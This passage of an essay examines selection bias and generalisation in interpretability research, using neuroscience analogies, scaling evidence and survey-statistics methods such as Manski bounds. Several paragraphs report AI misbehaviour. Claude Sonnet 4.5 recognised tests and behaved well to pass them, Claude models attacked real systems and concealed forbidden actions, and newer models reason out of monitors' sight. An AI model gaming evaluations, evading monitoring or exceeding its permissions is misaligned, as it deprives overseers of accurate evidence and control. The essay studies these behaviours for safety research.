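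Saskia de Vries, who led the study with Jérôme Lecoq and Michael Buice, did not think the earlier work had been a mistake. The neurons it described do exist, but they "turn out to be a very small fraction" of the cortex. Researchers already knew about less predictable neurons, but were surprised by how common they were.

Olshausen and Field's 15% and the Allen survey's "less than 10%" measure different things. Olshausen and Field estimated how much of V1's activity the models explained, based largely on work in cats and monkeys. The Allen figure is the share of neurons that followed the textbook pattern, in mice and in several visual areas. A model could still predict part of the activity of a neuron that didn't fit the pattern. The survey supports the suspicion that hand-picked neurons were atypical, but it doesn't confirm the 15% estimate.

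The survey also didn't sample the visual cortex at random. The researchers chose the areas and the lines of genetically modified mice, and each line determined which types of neuron carried the fluorescent protein. The stimuli were limited too, so a neuron in the unresponsive class might respond to an image it wasn't shown, or to something other than an image. Other groups had found that running affects these areas, so the team checked whether it could explain the activity, but it accounted for only a small part of the variation. Buice then prepared a ten-hour reel of nature documentaries to give the neurons more to respond to.

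The most serious objection is that the survey used mice, while the textbook model came from cats and monkeys, which see most sharply at the centre of their gaze. Mice evolved to see differently, and the Allen team acknowledged that mouse vision might work in a quite different way. Because the survey changed both the sampling method and the species, we can't tell whether Hubel and Wiesel's neurons were untypical of cat cortex, or were fairly typical of it and mice are different. A similar survey in cats or monkeys would be a much better test.

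Buice answered that the team wanted to know how the cortex computes, regardless of what it is computing. On this view, different parts of the cortex and different species share a universal way of computing, much as different computers can run the same programs. If so, the mouse is a good choice. But this view assumes that the species are similar enough, which is the point in dispute, so it runs into the extrapolator's circle again.

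### The choice of species

The Allen team used mice for practical reasons. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (2023) explains that researchers already had well-established genetic tools for mice and knew a great deal about their cell types. It also says that much of the foundational work on vision had used stimuli tuned by hand to suit each neuron, usually in one area at a time. The team wanted to move away from convenient neurons and stimuli, but they relied on a convenient animal to do so, because the fluorescent proteins that let them record from quiet neurons depended on the genetic tools available for mice.

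Biologists have an old argument for choosing animals this way. In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote that for a large number of problems there is some animal on which they can be most conveniently studied. His teacher, Christian Bohr, had wanted to measure the gases passing through each lung separately, so he used a tortoise whose windpipe divides high in the neck, where he could reach both branches. Hodgkin and Huxley used squid because some of their nerve fibres are wide enough to take an electrode lengthwise. The basic mechanism they found turned out to operate in mammals too.

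Krogh's principle is to start with a problem and look for the right animal, so different problems lead to different animals. A field can do the reverse, settling on one animal and then studying whatever problems suit it. The psychologist Frank Beach complained in 1950 that this had happened to comparative psychology, which was supposed to compare the behaviour of different species. In *The Snark Was a Boojum*, he counted the animals in 613 articles published between 1911 and 1948. The variety had shrunk, and by the end most of the articles were about the Norway rat. The topics had narrowed too, with learning and conditioning taking up a growing share. Rats are well suited to experiments on learning, but a field that studies few other animals can't discover which of its findings apply only to rats.

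Vision researchers have made similar complaints about their reliance on macaque monkeys. *What Can Simple Brains Teach Us about How Vision Works* (Zoccolan, Cox and colleagues, 2015) collects studies of rodents, birds, fish, insects and marmosets (small New World monkeys). Studying more species can reveal mechanisms that macaques lack and show which macaque mechanisms are general. If a bird and a monkey solve a visual problem in the same way despite very different brains, the solution probably depends less on the details of either brain.

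One reasonable argument for concentrating on a few species is that laboratories using the same animal can check one another's results, share tools and build on earlier studies. The Allen dataset is public, and its value to other researchers depends partly on how many of them also work on mice. If every laboratory chose a different species, they might not learn enough to explain any one brain. But a field still needs at least some work on other animals to find out how far its results extend beyond the common species.

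### A microprocessor and a dead salmon

Everything so far concerns which neurons, stimuli and animals researchers choose. Their methods of analysis could fail even if they recorded every neuron. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a variant, an Atari games console. Engineers designed the chip, so its workings are fully known. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that let them record all 3,510 transistors without noise, and they treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's behaviours.

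In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to one part of a brain. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and nearly half stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. A transistor that stopped only *Donkey Kong* does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that this game needed and the other two didn't, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The apparent specialisation also depends on the choice of games, because a fourth game might have needed the same transistor.

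Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen, as Hubel and Wiesel's successors did with neurons and images. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, although their function had little to do with it. Other methods picked up signals that the chip does use, such as its clock. But they concluded that the methods did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information, even with complete data.

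A chip differs from a brain in ways that limit this conclusion. One broken transistor can stop a chip, whereas a brain usually survives the loss of one neuron. A clock keeps the chip's parts in step, and engineers built the chip from a few standard circuits that may suit these methods badly. A method that fails on the chip could therefore still work on a brain. The study more strongly supports the claim that these methods can produce convincing but wrong results, since its tuning curves looked much like ones that neuroscientists publish.

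*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI from another episode in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an ordinary analysis, which found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. This kind of analysis divides the brain into thousands of small volumes and tests each one. With 10,000 volumes and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about ten will seem active by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

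The paper argues that interpretability has many false findings like the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. Several types of methods, including SAEs and even some that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One example is the similar description scores for features of trained and untrained Pythia models. The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. This would guard against explanations that fit anything, but it would not make the chosen cases representative, because a researcher could rigorously test an explanation of the Mary-and-John task and still know nothing about other tasks. The salmon and V1 therefore illustrate separate problems, and a method would have to address both.

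### How the comparison with AI works out

The sampling problem is much easier to solve in a neural network, because software can record every unit, including those that are almost never active. OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL covered every MLP neuron, and studying a random sample of units takes even less compute. But the bias can return when researchers study SAE features instead of neurons, because an SAE may miss rare features, much as an electrode tends to miss quiet neurons.

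Experiments on artificial neural networks are also easier to repeat. A network given the same input produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so researchers don't have to separate a model's errors from biological noise. They can also copy the network, disable an attention head in the copy and compare the two, whereas neuroscientists can't copy a monkey's brain and may have only a few hours to record from each neuron.

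Choosing stimuli is only partly easier for language models than it is in vision research. Ordinary text is plentiful, so nobody has to rely on artificial sentences about Mary and John. But testing every possible text is as impossible as testing every possible image. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ different 25-token passages. Researchers therefore have to decide which texts to use, and Gallant's results are a reason to check whether an explanation based on one kind of text also holds for another.

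Context causes much the same problem in neuroscience and interpretability. V1 neurons respond differently when their surroundings change, and circuit components behave differently when an experimenter replaces the activations around them. Researchers can at least vary that context systematically in networks. They also face pressure to tell a tidy story whatever system they study, and better recording will not remove that pressure.

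AI researchers are worse off in one respect, because their subject changes faster. The visual cortex of a laboratory mouse is much the same now as it was in Hubel and Wiesel's day, so a tool or finding from decades ago can still be useful. AI companies replace their models within months. An SAE trained on one model generally can't be used on the next, and a complete survey of GPT-2 XL describes a model that hardly anyone now uses for practical work. GPT-2 small remains popular in research partly because, as with the mouse, so many earlier results and tools apply to it.

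Language models are replaced quickly, which makes a single survey less valuable, but recording from them is easy enough that researchers could repeat the survey on each new model whose weights they can obtain. Repeated surveys would also show how much mechanisms differ between models. Most current language models are transformers trained on large amounts of overlapping text, and they may differ from one another less than mice differ from monkeys. Neuroscientists know that the species they study share ancestors and can look for the differences that evolution produced, but nobody has yet established which changes in a language model's design or training alter its mechanisms.

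## Has interpretability been shown to scale?

AI companies replace their models quickly, so an interpretability method stays useful only if it also works on later models, which are usually larger and more capable. Researchers who ask whether a method "scales" may mean any of three things. They may mean that it remains affordable and still produces readable output on larger models. They may mean that it works on more complex behaviour, such as misleading a user over a long conversation rather than choosing between two names. Or they may mean that it explains a larger share of what a model does.

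A method can do one of these things without the others. Suppose researchers trace the Mary-and-John circuit in models with 100 million, 10 billion and a trillion parameters. They have shown that the method runs on very large models. But the task is equally simple each time, so they haven't shown whether the method works on more complex behaviour. They can probably explain a smaller share of the largest model's behaviour than of the smallest's, because the largest model can do much more.

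The share of a model's mechanisms that researchers can explain may fall even as the number they can explain grows. If a method explains 40 of a small model's 100 mechanisms and 200 of a large model's 1,000, the number explained is five times as large, but the share drops from 40% to 20%. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

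### A filter that moves with the model

One way to test whether a method scales is to apply it to models of several sizes and compare its average scores. The comparison can mislead if the tasks depend on the model. Under MIB's 75% accuracy rule, for example, GPT-2 small qualifies on one of the six tasks, Qwen on two, Gemma on three and Llama on five. A trend in average scores across these models would combine any change in how well the method works with the change in tasks.

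The table uses invented scores for one method to show how this could happen. The small model can do only tasks A and B, and the large model can do all four.

| Task | Small model | Large model, if C and D are hard for the method | Large model, if C and D are easy for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | Left out | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| D | Left out | 0.40 | 0.95 |
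| Average | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

If C and D are hard, the average drops by 0.20 although the method works exactly as well as before on A and B. If they are easy, the average stays the same although the method has got worse on both of the old tasks. To separate the two effects, we can write

change in average = (change on A and B) + (large model's average on all four − its average on A and B)

This gives 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 when the new tasks are hard, and −0.10 + 0.10 = 0 when they are easy.

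Researchers could report only the tasks that all the models do well, but these are limited to what the smallest model can do, and there may be none. If Mueller and colleagues had applied the 75% rule strictly, GPT-2 small and Llama would have had no task in common, because Llama narrowly fails the only task on which GPT-2 small qualifies. This restriction also excludes every behaviour that appears only in larger models, which are often the ones that worry safety researchers most.

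### Larger models, familiar tasks

Induction heads are probably the best-known mechanism that researchers have found in models of many sizes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the head raises the score of "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. Disabling the heads in small models made only of attention layers made in-context learning much worse, which is causal evidence. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved sharply, but something else that formed in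 that period could have caused the improvement.

Researchers still disagree about how directly induction heads are involved in learning from examples in the prompt, as Trott notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different kinds of head in 12 language models and found that learning from a few solved examples depended mainly on heads that represent the task as a whole, especially in the larger models. Large models do contain induction heads, but these may explain less of this learning than they do in small models.

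*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The study covered only how the model gets from knowing the right answer to a multiple-choice question to producing its letter. Activation patching and other standard methods ran without much trouble and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that determined the output.

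Explaining those heads was harder. Some seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item". This explanation worked fairly well with the usual labels, A to D, but was only partly right when the researchers replaced them with random letters. The study is good evidence that circuit methods can run on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but they gave only a partial explanation of a very narrow skill.

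Researchers who study larger models still often use multiple-choice questions. In its *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Anthropic describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for harm and refusal interacted to make attention heads attend less to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

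This is strong causal evidence about a commercial model, and withholding an answer is more interesting than copying a letter. But the researchers say they picked this behaviour because it is simple to trigger, easy to measure and unambiguous. A circuit for choosing the wrong letter may explain little about how a chatbot responds to requests for dangerous advice in ordinary conversation, where it may refuse openly, answer vaguely or leave out a crucial step.

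### More complex behaviour

Some of the researchers who developed these methods doubt that they work well on complex behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and other members of an interpretability team explain why they gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They write that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments, long chains of reasoning and models that act as agents. Networks also compensate when a component is disabled, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads, so disabling a component can give a misleading picture of what it normally does.

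Their main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted that direction from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

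Nobody had planted this behaviour, and small models would have been of little use for studying it. So the result is much better evidence about complex behaviour than another multiple-choice circuit would be. But it is evidence about steering, which can change what a model does without explaining how the model does it. Google DeepMind accepts this, and presents the case as a sign that partial understanding can be enough. SAEs did no better than the simple steering direction, although researchers had spent far more effort on SAEs.

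The 8% figure can't be checked against ground truth. The auditors wanted to know how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it believed a situation was real. Steering may have removed only part of its awareness of being tested, in which case 8% could be too low. Or the direction may have included something else, such as general caution, and subtracting it may have caused misbehaviour that would never occur in real use. Steering with random directions at the same strength would show whether any disturbance of that size causes misbehaviour, but it couldn't rule out a side effect specific to the chosen direction. Google DeepMind calls ruling out side effects a "core difficulty".

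System cards, in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, usually have the same limitation. An interpretability tool's findings about a new model may be very useful, but they can't serve as a test of the tool unless somebody confirms them in another way.

Anthropic has since made more use of interpretability to investigate incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its context led it to act. People choose these cases because they are serious, whether or not they are easy to interpret, so the selection avoids one common source of bias. But it leaves out misbehaviour that nobody noticed. An account of why a model acted as it did in a single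 incident is also hard to test, because several motives may fit the same record.

Lindsey also suggests that tools that read activations may become more useful as models improve, because an investigator who reads only the text a model writes may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

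Growing uplift therefore doesn't show that a tool works better on more capable models. Suppose an investigator finds 80% of the problems in an older model, with or without the tool. In a newer model, the same investigator finds 50% without the tool and 65% with it. The uplift has grown from 0 to 15 percentage points, so the tool has become more useful, but the investigator now finds a smaller share of the problems even with it.

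### The share of a model that people can explain

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models have more readable parts. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the kind of experiment that Borowski and colleagues had done with Inception V1. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image networks. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. No model did better than Inception V1, which was almost ten years old, and some of the newest ones did worse.

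Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, reaches a much more hopeful conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that the final layers of Inception V1 were hard to read because of ordinary flaws in its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car.

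Training one design at many sizes isolates the effect of size better than comparing nine existing models, which also differ in other ways. But Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well many people could predict a unit's response, whereas "broadly readable" is the judgement of a researcher who had studied the networks for months. The two results are compatible if size matters little and architecture matters a lot.

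Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The audits counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. The OpenAI study had counted about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable by its most generous measure.

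The newer audits studied larger models but also used better tools and a different standard for what counts as one job, so the figures of 1.7% and 90% don't establish a trend with model size. Applying the new tools to GPT-2 XL would show how much of the improvement comes from the model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages.

The essay also describes a selection effect that may have made neurons look worse than they are. Researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts together partly because of one famous circuit in Inception V1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit in 2019, says it was the only one of its kind the team ever saw. The essay argues that the team misread it, because no later part of the network uses the combination to recover the car. If so,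 a single example helped persuade much of the field to study SAE features instead of neurons.

A companion study gives more detailed measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The main results were as follows:

- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by 2.9%.
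- A judge that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

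The repair test is the most informative, because a description has to be precise enough to replace part of the model. Distinguishing relevant passages from random text is much easier. For example, if a neuron responds to Colorado, few random passages will mention anything similar. But even the repair test doesn't measure how much of the whole model the descriptions explain. A simulation that works well for one neuron might fail if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, because small errors could build up from layer to layer.

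The increase of 2.9% is also harder to interpret than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, explains the problem using SAEs. Researchers often replace a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and report

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the loss when they set the activations to zero instead. Suppose that the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 10. The SAE recovers 7.8 / 8 = 97.5%, which sounds almost complete. But zeros do so much damage that nearly any reconstruction would look good next to them.

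Bushnaq suggests measuring the harm an SAE does to a model by how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. If lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 normally takes ten times as much computing power, then an SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 is equivalent to losing nine-tenths of the computing power. By a rough estimate of this kind, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that the conversion is hard to do accurately. In the hypothetical example above, a 2.9% increase from a loss of 2.0 would be equivalent to losing about half the computing power.

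The choice of measure affects conclusions about scaling. Further reductions in loss take more compute as models improve, so the same increase in loss is a larger setback for a better model. An SAE could recover 97.5% of the loss in both a small and a large model and still miss more of what the large model had learned. Google DeepMind's team found that SAEs ran on frontier models without breaking, but could not say what the remaining error meant and reported that it "shows no signs of going away".

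All these measurements also depend on the text that researchers run through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum reply to Goodfire, proposes testing the neuron descriptions on less ordinary text, such as nonsense, attempts to get round a model's safety training, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does, a demanding standard that the tools in CHIVE did not meet.

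### Which other models does a finding apply to?

If researchers find a mechanism in two models of different sizes, they still have to decide what makes it the same mechanism. The position of an attention head within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one model has no special connection with the third head in another. Trott suggests five ways in which mechanisms might correspond:

- Function: components in both models do the same job.
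- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Induction heads do well on the first four. Trott points out that their function is defined in terms of sequences of tokens, which every language model processes, and that it directly helps a model predict the next token. That is a good reason to expect induction heads in models of all sizes. But a mechanism for flattering users or recognising a safety test is much less directly connected to predicting text, so induction heads should not be treated as typical.

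Trott tested some of these correspondences on previous-token heads, which are even simpler. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention that a head gives from token *i* to token *j*, its score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size. In nearly all of these models, heads with high scores emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. In the larger models, these heads appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes.

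So a finding may hold across models in one respect and fail in another. The position of such a head in one Pythia model does not reliably predict its position in the next, but when it forms is fairly predictable. However, the range of models was narrow, since the largest was still small and all of them learned from the same data. Trott also says that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head does.

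To generalise further, researchers would need a representative sample of language models, and Trott finds no clear principles for choosing one. Psychologists have a similar problem, because they have relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Interpretability researchers outside the large companies can study only models whose weights they can obtain. That favours a few open families, some of which, like Pythia, exist mainly for research. Goodfire's results cover much larger models than Trott's, but those models are also open, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the results apply to unpublished architectures.

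Generalising from one model to another may also get easier. Some researchers expect larger models trained on more data to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Trott suggests that, if so, their mechanisms might also become more similar. Two large models could then resemble each other more than either resembles a small one, and results from GPT-2 small would be a poor guide to both.

### What different researchers count as progress

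Researchers who still hope to reverse-engineer whole networks look for evidence that people can describe a network's parts and predict what those parts do. Tigges and colleagues name three results that would have counted against neurons as useful units: neurons without identifiable roles, neurons that no short description could cover, and descriptions too vague to predict activity. Potts defends the goal of understanding whole networks by arguing that they are closed systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on.

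Google DeepMind's team wants evidence from proxy tasks, which are problems that researchers can measure now and whose solution should make them more confident about a larger goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently during tests. The team adopted this approach after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. They had improved the trade-off between how few features an SAE uses and how accurately it rebuilds activations, but felt they had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider SAEs good for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

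Their examples of proxy tasks include finding the hidden goal of a planted-behaviour model and predicting which changes to a prompt would stop an unwanted behaviour. AuditBench and CHIVE later tested tools on very similar tasks. Since the tools gave little consistent improvement in AuditBench and none in CHIVE, the approach has so far produced clearer evidence of what doesn't work than of progress.

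Choosing a proxy task also selects cases, so it can introduce the same bias. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss real strategic deception. They recommend regularly looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without achieving the real goal, and changing the task if that happens.

Critics worry about what this standard might exclude. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress is incremental. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum essay, argues that measuring success by practical results eventually crowds out measuring it by understanding. Its example is the natural-language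 autoencoder, which can produce a plausible description of a thought the model never had, and researchers can't trace which part of the activations led to the description.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how networks work, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. By this practical standard, a tool counts as progress if it catches a problem that other monitoring would have missed or identifies a cause that developers can correct.

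Google DeepMind's team says it made the change because it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, though it doesn't rule out later success. Lindsey mostly cites the growing need for interpretability in current safety work. A team could change for that reason even if it still expected reverse engineering to succeed eventually, so Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence against scaling than Google DeepMind's.

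## How can performance on the excluded cases be estimated?

Whether a team judges interpretability by understanding or by practical results, it needs to know how often a method works, including on cases nobody has tried. That requires an estimate of the mean score on the excluded cases. Survey statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1940s, because some people don't answer questionnaires. Their methods can't replace missing evidence, but they can show how little a set of results proves and which further tests would help most.

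### Which cases count, and for how much?

Before estimating an average, researchers have to decide how much each case counts. If case *i* has score *yᵢ* and weight *wᵢ*, the mean over the target population is

Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Weighting by use counts every conversation equally, so common behaviours matter most. This suits a developer who wants to know how often a tool will explain a user's complaint. Weighting by risk multiplies each case by the harm it could do. Suppose a tool explains 99 coding mistakes but fails on one case in which the model deceived a user. Its success rate weighted by use is 99%. If the deception is 100 times as harmful as a coding mistake, the rate weighted by risk is 99/199, or about 50%. Sharkey and colleagues ask for worst-case results as well as averages, which would at least make the failure visible.

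Researchers who want to understand a whole network may prefer to weight every internal unit equally, including neurons that are almost never active. A method can do well under one weighting and badly under another, so a success rate means little unless the weighting is stated.

The weighting can also change unintentionally. WildChat, the collection of real conversations behind CHIVE, contains many nearly identical prompts from automated programs. Karvonen and colleagues kept at most five prompts from each group sharing the same first 100 characters, and dropped conversations shorter than 400 characters or longer than 8,000. These rules made the cases more varied and reduced the computation needed, but the results no longer reflect how often different kinds of conversation occur in WildChat.

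The next step is to list the candidate cases before testing any, and record why each excluded case was left out. CHIVE comes close to this by reporting how many cases remained after each stage. For Gemma, it started with 4,714 prompts, which produced 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Requiring a concrete cause and equal numbers of true and false claims left 1,637 claims. Repeating the edits left 1,433, and removing edits that changed several things at once left 1,294.

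Suppose a team lists 100 behaviours, tests a method on 30 of them and explains 24. Of the other 70, it leaves out 30 because the model's answers are long, 20 because there is no obvious counterfactual prompt, and 20 because time runs out. If each behaviour counts equally, the team's success rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The six failures have to stay among the tested cases, because moving them to the excluded list as "unsuitable" would raise the success rate to 100% without any change in the method.

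One advantage of weighting by unit is that researchers can list every neuron, whereas they cannot list behaviours that nobody has noticed.

### What follows without any assumptions

Without assumptions about the 70 excluded behaviours, the team can say only that the method's success rate across all 100 is between 24% and 94%. The rate is 24% if the method would fail on every excluded behaviour and 94% if it would succeed on all of them.

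These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who revived the idea in economics around 1990. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had used it for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative.

The gap between the bounds always equals the excluded share, here 70 percentage points. Testing more cases of the same kind reduces that share and so narrows the gap, but only slightly, and hardly at all when the population is huge.

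Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show what this means for an election poll. In the summer of 2024, pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena College interviewed 1,532 voters after trying to reach more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. They reported a margin of error of 2.8 points. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, Trump's share could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Interpretability researchers usually test far less than 1.4% of their target population.

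A team that has to report one number could choose the midpoint of the bounds, which is 59% in the example. That estimate can be wrong by at most 35 points, while an estimate of 80% could be wrong by as much as 56. Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint for polls when nothing is known about non-respondents. The midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, but it isn't evidence that the true rate is near 59%.

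Modest assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the team assumes that the excluded behaviours are on average no easier for the method than the tested ones, the method would succeed on at most 80% of them, and the upper bound falls from 94% to 80%. This assumption seems reasonable for most circuit methods. It would be riskier for SAEs, which may do better on concepts nobody has thought to label than on those in a benchmark.

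The recorded reasons for exclusion can help too. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) uses such reasons in a study of HIV in Malawi. Some people's test results were missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved away. The researchers could plausibly treat these people as a random sample of everyone in the study, without assuming the same about everyone whose result was missing.

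In the example, the 20 behaviours that the team had no time for might be typical of all 100. If *r* is the overall rate, about 20*r* of them would succeed, so

100*r* = 24 + 20*r* + (successes among the other 50)

The last term is between 0 and 50, so *r* is between 24/80 and 74/80, or 30% and 92.5%. This is only a small improvement, and it assumes the team worked through its list in random order. If the team started with the easiest behaviours, the ones it never reached would be the hardest.

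Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) study user ratings, where people with strong opinions are more likely to respond. They solve two linear programs to find the lowest and highest average ratings consistent with the data, and use predictions from pretrained models to help narrow the range. Interpretability researchers could have a model predict which excluded cases a method would explain, but they would still need some real results to find out how accurate those predictions were.

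Bounds also require a score with a lowest and highest possible value, such as a success rate. MIB's faithfulness ratio can rise above 1, so researchers would first have to cap it or count how often it passes a threshold.

### Testing a random sample of the excluded cases

The best way to learn about the excluded cases is to test a random sample of them. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for surveys in 1946, building on earlier work by Jerzy Neyman. In their method, surveyors send out a cheap questionnaire, which many people never return, then pick a random sample of those people and make an intensive effort to interview them. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes a later use of the method in a large American survey.

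Suppose the team draws 14 of its 70 excluded behaviours at random, and the method explains 3 of them. The estimate takes three steps:

1. The success rate in the follow-up sample is 3/14, or about 21%.
2. At that rate, the method would explain about 15 of the 70 excluded behaviours.
3. Adding the 24 known successes gives 39 out of 100, or 39%.

The reported rate of 80% was therefore about twice the estimated one. But 14 is a small sample. A standard formula for the 95% range of a proportion, due to Edwin Wilson, is

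[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *s* = 3/14, *n* = 14 and *z* = 1.96, the formula gives a range of about 8% to 48%, or 5 to 33 of the 70 excluded behaviours. The overall rate is therefore roughly 29% to 57%. The 14 tests have narrowed the range for the overall rate from 70 percentage points to 28. If the team instead tested 28 excluded behaviours and explained 6, the overall rate would be about 31% to 52%.

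The calculation depends on the team testing all 14 behaviours it drew. If the team replaces a difficult behaviour with a more convenient one, the original bias returns.

It also depends on each case giving the same result in the follow-up as it would have given in the first round. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) call this condition outcome stability in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*. Surveyors can break it by interviewing people in person after first writing to them, if people answer differently face to face. An interpretability team would break it by spending a week on each follow-up behaviour after spending a day on each of the first 30. The team might then find that the method works on messy cases given enough labour, which is useful but not comparable with the 80%.

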